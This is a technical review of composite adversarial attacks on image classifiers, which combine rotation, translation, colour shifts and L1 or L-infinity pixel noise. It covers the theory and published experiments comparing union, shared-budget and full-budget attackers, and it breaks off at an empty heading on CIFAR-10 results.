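# Composite adversarial attacks that combine several perturbation types in one input

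## Perturbation types, budgets and ways of combining them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the textbook case, the attacker adds faint noise to a photograph, and the model names the wrong object even though people see the same picture. Most attacks and defences deal with one kind of alteration at a time. A composite attack applies two or more kinds to the same image, such as a small rotation, then a shift in hue, then noise too faint to notice.

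Researchers still tend to study one perturbation type at a time. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines an adversarial perturbation as noise inside a ball of fixed radius, and *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on protecting object detectors, notes that most work on adversarial training has stayed with one kind of noise. Some recent work considers several types. *TaFD* (2026) argues that deployed systems need robustness to noise, colour and geometric attacks together, and describes a sharp trade-off between them. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers noise and 18 other attacks. It lists combined perturbations as future work, although Tramèr and Boneh (2019) had already built some in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

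### Losses and perturbation sets

An image x is a list of pixel values, here between 0 and 1. A classifier f gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. A loss function L measures how badly the classifier does on an image whose true label is y. An attacker tries to raise this loss, which training lowers. The usual choice of L is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

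*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an input that looks similar to the original but gets a different label from the classifier. Nobody has a formal account of what looks similar to a person, so researchers fix a perturbation set S, which contains the changes that the attacker may make. A perturbation type is one family of such changes, and its budget is the limit on how large they may be.

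### Three ways to measure noise

For pixel noise, the budget is a limit on a norm, which measures the size of the whole change as a single number. In an image of four grey pixels, for example, one attacker might add 0.03 to all four pixels, while another adds 0.12 to only one.

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and it is 0.12 for both.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares: 0.06 for the spread-out change, 0.12 for the concentrated one.
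- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value: 0.03 against 0.12.

An L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel value, while an L1 budget limits the sum of all the changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing four values by 0.03 each fits both an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), a common choice, and an L1 budget of 0.12. Changing one value by 0.12 fits only the L1 budget. L-infinity noise is therefore faint and spread across the whole image, while an L1 attacker can put the whole budget into a few strong changes.

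At realistic budgets, neither the L-infinity set nor the L1 set contains the other. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, Tramèr and Boneh use an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. Each image has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 4/255 stays within the L-infinity budget but gives an L1 norm of about 48, far over the L1 budget. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 stays within the L1 budget but exceeds the L-infinity budget. A model that Tramèr and Boneh had hardened against L-infinity noise alone kept 71.0% accuracy under that noise but only 16.4% under L1 noise.

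### Why a small rotation is a huge change

Spatial perturbations move pixels rather than changing their values. Rotation-translation (RT) recurs in this literature and has three parameters: an angle and two shifts. Engstrom and colleagues allow up to 30 degrees of rotation and shifts of about 10% of the image size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Moved pixels rarely land on the grid, so the software interpolates between neighbours, and it fills the empty corners with black. Semantic perturbations are a wider family that includes changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and orientation that should leave the image's meaning intact. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) gives each of these its own interval as a budget. The standard is looser than for noise, because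 the claim is only that the correct label stays the same, even when the change is as noticeable as a 30-degree tilt.

Lp norms, such as L1, L2 and L-infinity, are a poor measure of small rotations and shifts because they can be large even when the change is barely visible. Rotating an MNIST image by 4 degrees moves a pixel near the edge, 14 pixels from the centre, by about one pixel. If a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 tall, shifts sideways by one pixel on a black background, 20 pixels go from white to black and 20 from black to white. The L-infinity norm of this change is 1, the largest possible, the L1 norm is 40 and the L2 norm is about 6.3. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST budgets for these norms are 0.3, 10 and 2 respectively, so a shift that a reader would hardly notice measures more than three times the budget in each norm.

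Spatial changes to real images can also produce large Lp distances. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), Rowe, Thérien and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted the entire CIFAR-10 test set and found that no image stayed within the usual Lp limits. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plots the L2 and L-infinity distances for shifts of an MNIST digit and reports large distances for small shifts.

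Raising the noise budget until it covers rotations does not work, because an L-infinity budget of 1 would let the attacker swap the image for any other image. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that even a change with a small norm can remove an important edge and alter what people see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in an Lp norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Noise, movement and colour therefore need separate perturbation sets with separate budgets. The types also differ in structure. *TaFD* finds that noise attacks concentrate their energy in fine detail, while a colour attack produces smooth shifts across the whole picture.

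### Finding adversarial examples

The standard search method for noise is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original image and repeats one update, here in the L-infinity version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attacker moves every value by a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π returns the result to the allowed set. For L-infinity noise, this means clipping each value to within the budget of its original value. The equivalent step for L1 noise changes one value at a time and is very slow, so Tramèr and Boneh wrote a variant that changes many at once.

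Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Gradient steps work less well for rotations and shifts. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 92.62% clean accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient steps on the angle and shifts lowered accuracy only to 62.69%, while trying every point on a grid of 775 rotations and shifts lowered it to 2.80%. The loss, as a function of angle and shift, has many low peaks where a gradient method gets stuck, and a composite attack that includes rotations and shifts has the same problem.

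### Training against an attack

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples that an attack generates against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem over the model's parameters θ:

min over θ of E( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples the attack finds. The training protects only against perturbations in S, and the protection is only as good as the inner search.

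TRADES is a variant from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It separates accuracy from stability:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x), f(x′))

S(x) is the set of altered images that the perturbation budget allows for x. The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second compares the model's predictions on the altered and clean images, without using the true label, and β sets its weight. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, Zhang and colleagues measured 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy at β = 6.

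Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 20 of those 80, robust accuracy is 60% and attack success rate is 25%.

Both numbers depend on the attack, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack was designed to address this problem with a fixed set of four attacks (two improved versions of PGD and two of different design) that have no settings to tune. When Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on more than 50 published models, it lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by over 10%. AutoAttack is an ensemble rather than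 a composite attack, because its four methods search the same perturbation set separately and their outputs are not stacked.

### Four attackers over two sets

Suppose an attacker has two perturbation types, with sets S₁ and S₂. The table uses rotation up to 30 degrees and L-infinity noise up to 8/255 as the example. βS₁ means S₁ with its budget scaled down by a factor β (not the β in TRADES), and "then" means addition when both types are noise.

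| Attacker | Allowed changes to one image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single type | S₁ | Up to 30° |
| Union | S₁ ∪ S₂ | Up to 30°, or up to 8/255 of noise |
| Affine | r₁ then r₂, with r₁ in βS₁ and r₂ in (1 − β)S₂, for any β from 0 to 1 | At β = ½, up to 15° and up to 4/255 |
| Full-budget composition | r₁ then r₂, with r₁ in S₁ and r₂ in S₂ | Up to 30° and up to 8/255 |

The union adversary picks whichever perturbation type works best on each image but never mixes types. To defend against it, Tramèr and Boneh propose the "max" strategy, which runs an attack of each type on every training image and trains the model on the worst example found.

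Each set in the table contains the one above it:

S₁ ⊆ union ⊆ affine ⊆ full-budget composition

An affine adversary who sets β to 1 or 0 uses a single perturbation type at full strength, so the affine set includes the union. Full-budget composition includes the affine set because a scaled-down perturbation is still within the original budget. A two-pixel example shows that the three sets differ. Let the L-infinity budget be 0.1 and the L1 budget 0.15. Half of (0.1, 0.1) plus half of (0.15, 0) is (0.125, 0.05), which the affine adversary may use but which lies outside the union because it exceeds both budgets. Adding the two perturbations at full size gives (0.25, 0.1), which only full-budget composition allows. Tramèr and Boneh prove, however, that for some models and perturbation types the larger affine set causes no more errors than the union.

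Researchers disagree about which of the two composite attackers to worry about. Rowe and colleagues object that a shared budget constrains the attacker unreasonably. Their rotated images look the same to a person with or without the noise, so there is no obvious reason why rotating an image should use up part of the noise allowance. That seems right for real attackers, but a shared budget is still useful in experiments. An attacker with two full budgets has a larger total allowance as well as more types of perturbation, so splitting one budget comes closer to isolating the effect of mixing types.

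Order also matters when a change is something other than addition. For example, if a brightness change adds 0.1 and a contrast change multiplies by 1.5, a pixel of value 0.5 becomes 0.9 when brightness is applied first and 0.85 when contrast is applied first. An attacker combining rotation with L-infinity noise does at least as well by rotating first, because a later rotation averages neighbouring noise values, which can only weaken them. Six perturbation types, each used once, can be applied in 720 orders, and Hsiung and colleagues treat the choice of order as part of the attack.

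Because of these containments, a model that withstands full-budget composition also withstands everything higher in the table. But defenders mostly train and test in the top two rows, so they need to know whether robustness to each perturbation type, or to their union, carries over to their combination.

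## Mixing two perturbations under a shared budget

Tramèr and Boneh prove that if a linear classifier is robust to the union of two kinds of Lp noise, it is also robust to mixtures of them, provided the attacker must split one budget between the two. They also prove that this result fails for some non-linear classifiers, and for rotations even when the classifier is linear. They then attacked trained networks with mixtures to see which of these cases real models resemble.

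### The affine set is a convex hull

The affine adversary combines a perturbation from βS₁ with one from (1 − β)S₂, and may choose a different β for each image. When S₁ and S₂ are Lp balls, every member of βS₁ is β times some full-size perturbation a from S₁, and every member of (1 − β)S₂ is 1 − β times some full-size perturbation c from S₂. An affine perturbation therefore always has the form

r = βa + (1 − β)c

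This is a weighted average of a and c, so it lies on the line segment between them. The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of any number of its points. For two Lp balls with p of at least 1, the affine set is the convex hull of their union. Any weighted average of points from the two balls can be grouped by ball. Each ball is convex, so the average of its group lies inside it, and the overall average is therefore a weighted average of one point from each ball.

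Scaling up the budgets in the earlier two-pixel example tenfold gives 1 for L-infinity and 1.5 for L1. The L-infinity set is then a square with corners at (±1, ±1), and the L1 set is a diamond whose tips, at 1.5 on each axis, extend past the sides of the square. The hull adds eight thin triangles between the tips and the corners, and these are all that the affine attacker gains over the union attacker. The mixture from that example, now (1.25, 0.5), lies in one of these triangles, halfway between a corner and a tip.

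### Why a linear classifier loses nothing

A linear classifier computes a score w · x + b and predicts the class from its sign. A perturbation r changes the score by w · r, and for an affine perturbation this is

w · r = β(w · a) + (1 − β)(w · c)

An average of two numbers cannot be larger than both, so the union attacker can already match the affine attacker's largest shift by using a or c alone. An attack succeeds when the shift is larger than the image's distance from a score of zero. The two attackers therefore break exactly the same images. This is Tramèr and Boneh's Claim 3, and it holds for any data distribution.

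With w = (3, 1) and the budgets above, the best L-infinity attack moves both features by 1 and shifts the score by 3 + 1 = 4. The best L1 attack puts the whole 1.5 on the first feature and shifts the score by 4.5. With β = ½, the attacker has an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which shifts the score by 2, and an L1 budget of 0.75, which shifts it by 2.25, for a total of 4.25. Every other split also gives a total between 4 and 4.5. An attacker with both full budgets would shift the score by 8.5, and for this classifier all of the increase comes from the larger budget rather than from mixing. An image with a score of 6 would therefore withstand any mixture under a shared budget but fall to full-budget composition.

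The two kinds of noise call for different defences because an L-infinity attack shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while an L1 attack shifts it by ε times the largest absolute weight. Spreading weight over many features helps against L1 noise, and concentrating it on a few can help against L-infinity noise. A NeurIPS reviewer of Tramèr and Boneh's paper pointed out that Demontis and colleagues had already investigated both this trade-off and affine attacks for linear classifiers in 2016.

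The proof also has a geometric version. The inputs that a linear classifier assigns to one class fill a half-space, which is convex, so a half-space that contains both balls also contains their hull. Croce and Hein (2019) use this fact to build certificates in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. Tramèr and Boneh say that their proof extends to models that are locally linear within the two balls around each data point. Strictly, the model has to be linear across the whole hull, because the added triangles lie outside both balls, where linearity inside the balls doesn't constrain the score.

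### A non-linear classifier that the mixture breaks

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 11 gives a case in which a model can resist the union but no model can resist the mixture. It uses a toy classification task from Tsipras and colleagues, in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y about 97.7% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean 2y/√d. With d = 400 that mean is 0.1y, so a single weak feature carries very little information about the label, but all 400 together carry a lot.

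The union attacker can use either an L-infinity budget of 3/√d (0.15 here) or an L1 budget of 3. L-infinity noise of this size can shift the mean of every weak feature past zero, but it barely moves x₀. L1 noise can flip x₀, but it can shift 400 weak features only slightly at once.

An affine attacker with β = 2/3 gets two thirds of the L-infinity budget, a share of 0.1, and one third of the L1 budget, a share of 1. The attacker uses the L1 share to set x₀ to zero and the L-infinity share to shift every weak feature's mean to zero. This leaves only noise in the weak features, so the input holds no information about the label y, and every classifier is wrong at least 50% of the time.

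Against the union, Tramèr and Boneh propose this classifier, written here for d = 400:

f(x) = sign( 3 · sign(x₀) + 0.1 · (x₁ + … + x₄₀₀) )

The weak features contribute 4 to the score of a typical input with label +1, with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the score of such an input under each attack. A positive score means the input is classified correctly.

| Attack | Contribution of x₀ | Contribution of weak features | Score |
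|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| L-infinity, 0.15 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| L1, 3 | −3 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Affine, β just under 2/3 | −3 | about 0 | about −3 |

The function sign(x₀) limits how much the L1 attacker can change the score through the strong feature. Pushing x₀ just past zero changes the score by 6, and pushing it further has no effect. The attacker has to use the rest of the L1 budget on the weak features, where each unit moves the score by only 0.1. If the classifier used 3x₀ instead of 3 · sign(x₀), the L1 attacker could put all 3 units into x₀ and shift the score by 9, which would raise the error to about 84%. No linear classifier can get below 50% error against this union, because by Claim 3 its error against the union equals its error against the mixture.

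Tramèr and Boneh calculate that the non-linear classifier's error against the union is 35% or less. They make a small mistake by assuming that flipping the sign of x₀ uses 2 units of the attacker's L1 budget, when just over 1 is enough. Correcting this raises the error at d = 400 to about 36%, but lowering the weight on sign(x₀) from 3 to 2.9 brings it down to about 34%, so the theorem still holds. An attacker who mixes the two perturbations, flipping x₀ and shifting the weak features as in the last row of the table, makes this classifier wrong at least 93% of the time, far above the general lower bound of 50%.

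The region of inputs that this classifier gets right is not convex. It contains the endpoints of both single-type attacks but not the points between them, which Claim 3 rules out for linear models. The choice of budgets also matters. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in the same task with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 and an L1 budget of 2, no classifier can average better than 50% accuracy across the two separate attacks, so there would be no robustness left for a mixed attack to reduce.

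### Rotation and noise beat the union even for linear models

Rotation-translation (RT) behaves differently because its effect is not proportional to its budget. Tramèr and Boneh show this in Theorem 4 with a simplified model of RT. They arrange the features of the toy task in a grid, draw x₀ from a normal distribution centered on y, and treat a small rotation or shift as a swap of x₀ with the feature at one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49. Scaling the RT budget by β reduces the number of positions to βN.

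Suppose the classifier is linear, with positive weights, and its largest weight is on x₀. The attacker looks for an input where x₀ is large and another feature, x₁, is small, and swaps their values. The largest weight now multiplies the small value, which lowers the score by (w₀ − w₁)(x₀ − x₁). The attacker then adds L-infinity noise, which shifts every feature a little to lower the score further.

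If the most damaging position is right next to x₀, the attacker can make the swap with a choice of only two positions, staying put or moving one step. This uses 2/49 of the RT budget and leaves about 96% of the noise budget. Suppose an input has a score of 4.4, and the best swap and full-strength noise each lower it by 4. Either attack alone leaves a score of 0.4, so the union attacker fails. The affine attacker makes the swap and then adds noise at 47/49 of full strength, which lowers the score by about 3.8 more, to about −3.4.

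Claim 3 does not apply because the affine RT attacker scales down the rotation or translation and then adds noise, instead of averaging two images. If the attacker blended a moved image with a noisy one, pixel by pixel, a linear classifier's score on the blend would lie between its scores on the two images, and the attacker would gain nothing. But a short move may do as much harm as a long one, or nearly as much.

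The theorem shows that the affine attacker's error rate is strictly higher than the union attacker's, but not by how much. A real rotation also moves every pixel rather than swapping two, so experiments are needed to measure how much the mixture gains in practice.

### How the attacks work

To mix L1 and L-infinity noise, Tramèr and Boneh keep two perturbations for each image and update them in alternation. The L-infinity part can use the ordinary PGD step. The L1 part uses their faster variant, Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE), which repeats four operations:

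1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation.
2. Keep only the components whose absolute value is at or above a chosen percentile q, and replace each with its sign.
3. Scale the result to an L1 norm of 1, multiply it by the step size and add it to the perturbation.
4. Project the perturbation back onto the L1 ball.

SLIDE also skips any pixel value already at 0 or 1 if the gradient would push it out of range. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, setting q = 99% changes about 31 values per step. Training with a fixed q made the model overfit to perturbations of that sparsity, so Tramèr and Boneh drew q at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack.

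For RT and L-infinity noise, they draw random rotations of up to 30β degrees and shifts of up to 3β pixels. They run an L-infinity attack with budget (1 − β)ε on each rotated and shifted image and keep the worst result. This search is weaker than the one they used for their union figures, which tried every rotation and shift on a grid. They do not report which values of β they used. A finer search over β could only make the affine attacks stronger, so the accuracies below are upper limits on the models' accuracy against an ideal affine attacker.

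### What happened to trained networks

The targets were networks trained against the union with the "max" strategy. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 test images.

| Dataset | Perturbation types | Union | Affine | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity and RT | 83.8 | 62.6 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity and RT | 65.7 | 56.0 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 |

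The MNIST model's error rate more than doubled, from 16.2% to 37.4%, even though the attacker was limited to the shared budget, which Rowe and colleagues consider too restrictive. Because the search over rotations was weaker, the two RT drops are probably underestimates.

The table has no row for L1 and L-infinity noise on MNIST because of gradient masking. The loss is so flat around many images that gradient steps have no useful direction, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained MNIST model kept 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE but only 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. An alternating gradient attack would therefore be a poor test of such a model's robustness.

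The 3.1-point drop in the last row is probably not due to chance, although Tramèr and Boneh treat it as a tie. They write that affine combinations of Lp perturbations are no stronger than the union, and they explain this by Claim 3 and by earlier observations that networks are close to linear near the data. If the two accuracies came from separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and chance could easily account for the drop. But both figures describe the same model and, it seems, the same images. If so, at least 31 images withstood the union attacks but fell to the affine attack. For a paired test to find the drop insignificant, about 110 other images would have had to fall to the union attacks but withstand the affine one, which seems unlikely because the affine set contains the whole union.

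So the drop is probably more than sampling noise. It is harder to tell whether mixing caused it, because the single-type attacks may have been too weak. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) found that SLIDE projects onto the L1 ball and then clips to the valid pixel range. Clipping shrinks the perturbation again, which leaves part of the budget unused and part of the allowed set out of reach. They tested a model trained with multi steepest descent (MSD), Maini and colleagues' method for training against L1, L2 and L-infinity noise together. At an L1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, this model kept 51.7% accuracy under SLIDE but 46.5% under an L1 version of AutoAttack.

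That difference of 5.2 points is larger than the 3.1 in dispute. Tramèr and Boneh also ran two other L1 attacks, which lowered their model's L1 accuracy only from 63.1% to 62.5%. A better L1 attack might have fooled the model on some of the 31 images without mixing. But the mixed attack also relied on SLIDE, so a better L1 step might have strengthened it too. The safest conclusion is that mixing the two kinds of noise gained at most a few points over the 2019 attacks. Such a small gain is consistent with a network that is roughly linear near the data, and it is much smaller than the gain from adding RT.

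### Later tests on stronger models

No paper up to 2026 appears to have directly repeated the shared-budget L1 and L-infinity attack on a stronger model. Work on multiple norms has mostly studied the union. *RAMP* (2024), a training method for robustness to several norms, uses union accuracy as its main measure. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and found that their worst-case robustness over separate norms was on average 23.5 points below their L-infinity robustness. This gap shows that a second perturbation type can matter a lot even when it is not mixed with the first.

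The best indirect evidence comes from *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021). Croce and Hein trained CIFAR-10 models on L1 perturbations with a budget of 12 and L-infinity perturbations with a budget of 8/255, one type per batch, and also tested them on L2 perturbations with a budget of 0.5. The largest L2 ball inside the union of the L1 and L-infinity balls has a radius of about 0.22, while the largest inside their convex hull has a radius of about 0.62. Many L2 perturbations of size 0.5 therefore lie outside the union, but all of them lie inside the hull, where an affine attacker could reach them by mixing the two types.

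The models resisted these perturbations well. A small network trained from scratch kept 66.4% accuracy under L2 attack, compared with 68.7% for a network trained directly on L2 noise. The first network's accuracy was 43.0% under L-infinity attack alone and 42.4% under the worst of all three attacks. Therefore, at most 0.6% of all images withstood the L-infinity attack but not the L2 attack.

In a further experiment, Croce and Hein varied the two training budgets so that the L2 radius inside the hull stayed at about 0.62 while the radius inside the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. L2 robustness hardly changed. They conclude that the hull result, which they can prove only for linear classifiers, also holds empirically for deep networks. This supports Tramèr and Boneh's explanation, but the test is mild because an L2 ball of radius 0.5 fills only the inner part of the hull, and an affine attacker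 can also search the rest.

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui et al., 2022) reports a much larger gain from mixing norms, but without a shared budget. At each step, the attack computes an L1, an L2 and an L-infinity update and chooses one of the three for each pixel, learning the choice by gradient ascent on a set of weights. It then projects the pixels assigned to each norm separately, giving each group that norm's full budget. The attack reduced an MSD-trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 26.0%, compared with 44.1% under the best single-norm attack.

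In the linear example, where w = (3, 1), separate budgets let this attacker use the full L1 budget of 1.5 on the first feature and the full L-infinity budget of 1 on the second, for a shift of 4.5 + 1 = 5.5. An affine attacker can reach at most 4.5. The advantage can be greater in an image with thousands of values, because the attacker can use the L1 budget on a few dozen of them and the full L-infinity budget on nearly all the others. The result is therefore closer to full-budget composition and does not affect Claim 3. Tran and colleagues give no figure for the union, so the drop of 18 points is not a comparison with it. That probably makes little difference, because accuracy under the union was only 1.0 point lower than under L-infinity noise alone for the MSD model that Croce and Hein trained.

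Mixing helped less on other models. On three ImageNet models trained against L-infinity noise, Tran and colleagues' attack beat the best single-norm attack by 1.9 to 7.6 points. On CIFAR-10 models trained only against L-infinity noise, it did worse than L1 AutoAttack alone. One model kept 20.7% accuracy under their attack, compared with 10.7% under L1 AutoAttack. Their attack can choose the L1 update for every pixel, so an ideal search would do at least nearly as well as a pure L1 attack. The gap suggests that the search is weak, and that the MSD model's real accuracy under this kind of mixing may be well below 26.0%.

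## Rotation and translation followed by pixel noise, each at full budget

In *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017), the first version of *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues combined rotation and translation with pixel noise, giving each its full budget. They kept the limits of their purely spatial attack and used PGD to add L-infinity noise on top. Two years later, Tramèr and Boneh split one budget between rotation and noise.

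They ran this attack on models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some models had ordinary training, some had seen randomly rotated and shifted images in training, and one model each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had been trained against noise. For each model they raised the noise budget step by step and measured accuracy under noise alone, under noise with a random RT, and under noise with an RT chosen by grid search to do the most damage in combination with the noise. The noise budgets were small, and on CIFAR-10 they stopped at 2/255, a quarter of the common 8/255.

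The 2017 version describes the combined effect as additive and sometimes super-additive, and the final version calls it approximately additive. An additive effect means that if noise alone lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points and RT alone lowers it by 30, both together lower it by about 50. A union attacker can never lower accuracy by more than the sum, because it succeeds only on images where one of the two types succeeds by itself. A super-additive loss therefore proves that some images fool the model only when the two types are combined. An additive loss doesn't prove this, because it could also arise if noise and RT succeeded on different images and combining them fooled the model on no others.

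Training against noise gave little or no protection against RT. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 80.21% to 6.02% under the grid search, not much better than the ordinary model's 2.80%. On MNIST, the noise-trained model did worse than the ordinary one, at 1.20% compared with 26.02%. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are close to independent. If so, a defender would have to train for both, but their experiments did not test whether training on each type separately also protects against the combination.

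### Noise around every rotated image

Rowe and colleagues tested rotation and translation followed by pixel noise in 2022. They gave their attacker both budgets in full because they saw no reason for a rotation to use up part of the noise budget. By their standard, a robust classifier should be no more vulnerable to noise on a rotated image than to noise on the original.

Their attacker can reach any image in the set

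A(x) = { T(x; θ, a, b) + Δ : |θ| ≤ 30°, |a| ≤ 3, |b| ≤ 3, ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

Here T rotates the image by θ and then shifts it by a pixels horizontally and b vertically, and Δ is the noise. The noise budget ε is 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The composite set contains an L-infinity ball around every allowed rotated and shifted version of the image. The union of the two separate perturbation sets contains only the ball around the original image, plus the rotated and shifted images without noise.

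*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) considers a classifier that gives every image the same label as its rotated copy. Such a classifier meets the standard exactly, because rotating an image before adding noise gives the attacker no advantage. If noise fools the classifier on the rotated image, the attacker could rotate that noise back and fool the classifier on the original, since rotation moves the noise values without making them larger.

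The argument holds only if the classifier is invariant on noisy images as well as clean ones, which is a much stronger condition. It is also exact only for changes that rearrange whole pixels, such as quarter turns. A rotation by 17 degrees blends neighbouring pixels and pushes the corners out of the frame. Even so, the gap between a model's accuracy under noise alone and its accuracy under composition is a useful measure of how far the model is from this kind of invariance.

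### Why no linear classifier can cope

Rowe and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 uses nearly the same toy task as Tramèr and Boneh, with d features in total. The strong feature matches the label y at least half the time, and each weak feature has a mean of ηy, where η is at least 1/√d. The noise budget is 2η, just enough to shift each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. An RT again swaps the strong feature with another, here at any of N = d/8 positions.

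By the theorem, no linear classifier sign(w · x) can exceed 50% robust accuracy against this attacker. On clean data with η = 3/√d, however, a linear classifier that adds up the weak features is right more than 99% of the time.

Rowe and colleagues argue by contradiction. If some linear classifier beat 50%, the best one would put no weight on positions that the strong feature cannot reach, because after the noise the features there point to the wrong label on average. It would also have to weight all reachable positions equally, since the attacker would otherwise move the strong feature to the position with the least weight. They then show that this equal-weight classifier does not beat 50%.

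There is a shorter way to the same bound. Let m be the smallest absolute weight on any reachable position. The attacker moves the strong feature there and uses the noise to push every feature by 2η towards the wrong label. The strong feature now adds at most m(1 − 2η) to the score for the correct label. The other N − 1 reachable features all have weights of at least m, so on average each subtracts at least ηm. The average score for the correct label is therefore no more than

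m(1 − 2η) − (N − 1)ηm = m(1 − (N + 1)η)

If (N + 1)η is at least 1, this is zero or negative. The random variation in the weak features is symmetric, so the classifier is right at most half the time.

For a grid of 32 × 32 features, d is 1,024. With η = 1/32 and N = 128, the bracket is about −3. Only 31 positions would be enough, and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 49, so the result does not require an unrealistically large spatial budget. Because of a small arithmetic error in the published proof, Rowe and colleagues state the theorem for d ≥ 24. The correct calculation requires d ≥ 47, which makes no difference at real image sizes.

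The theorem does not cover non-linear models, and Rowe and colleagues suggest that large enough networks may escape it. They have little room to do so in the toy task. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 covers every classifier, linear or not, in an almost identical setting where the strong feature is normally distributed around y. With the same noise budget and N positions, the average error over the two *separate* attacks is at least ½ − O(1/√N). A composite attacker can do everything that either single-type attacker can, so the same lower bound applies to composition. At N = 49 the correction is 1/7 times an unspecified constant, so a non-linear classifier may be able to keep its error somewhat below ½, but this possible gap shrinks as N grows.

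This also limits what we can conclude from Theorem 4.1 about composition. If noise and RT are each already nearly impossible to defend against separately, a linear classifier's failure against both together doesn't show that combining them caused the failure. Tramèr and Boneh's proof that mixing RT and noise is strictly stronger than their union is better evidence on that point. Neither theorem applies to a network trained on photographs, where the information about the label is not concentrated in one movable pixel.

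### The Worst-on-Worst attack

To attack trained networks, Rowe and colleagues search for the RT and the noise one after the other:

1. Rotate and shift the image in 300 ways, using 12 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts.
2. Keep the version on which the classifier does worst.
3. Add noise to that version within the full budget ε, using either PGD or Adaptive AutoAttack.

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) introduces Adaptive AutoAttack, which chooses starting points to suit each model instead of drawing them at random. During the attack, it also drops images that are hard to attack, which leaves more steps for the rest.

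The weak point is step 2, because the worst image before the noise may not be the worst after it. Suppose one rotation leaves the correct class ahead by 1.0, and noise can lower this lead by up to 0.8. Another rotation leaves a lead of 1.5, but noise can lower it by up to 2.0 because the rotated image is more sensitive. Worst-on-Worst picks the first rotation and fails, although the second would have worked. The accuracies that Rowe and colleagues report are therefore upper bounds on the models' accuracy against an ideal attacker.

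The obvious remedy is to add noise to every candidate RT and keep the best result. With 20 PGD steps for each of 300 candidates, this takes 6,000 gradient steps per image instead of 20. That is a lot of computation for a full test set but manageable for a sample of a thousand images. Running PGD on only the ten or twenty worst candidates would take even less. Engstrom and colleagues had already looked for the RT that combines best with noise, and Tramèr and Boneh ran a noise attack on each of their randomly drawn rotations. Rowe and colleagues report no such check, so nobody can tell from their results how far the true accuracies lie below the published ones.

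### Results on CIFAR-10

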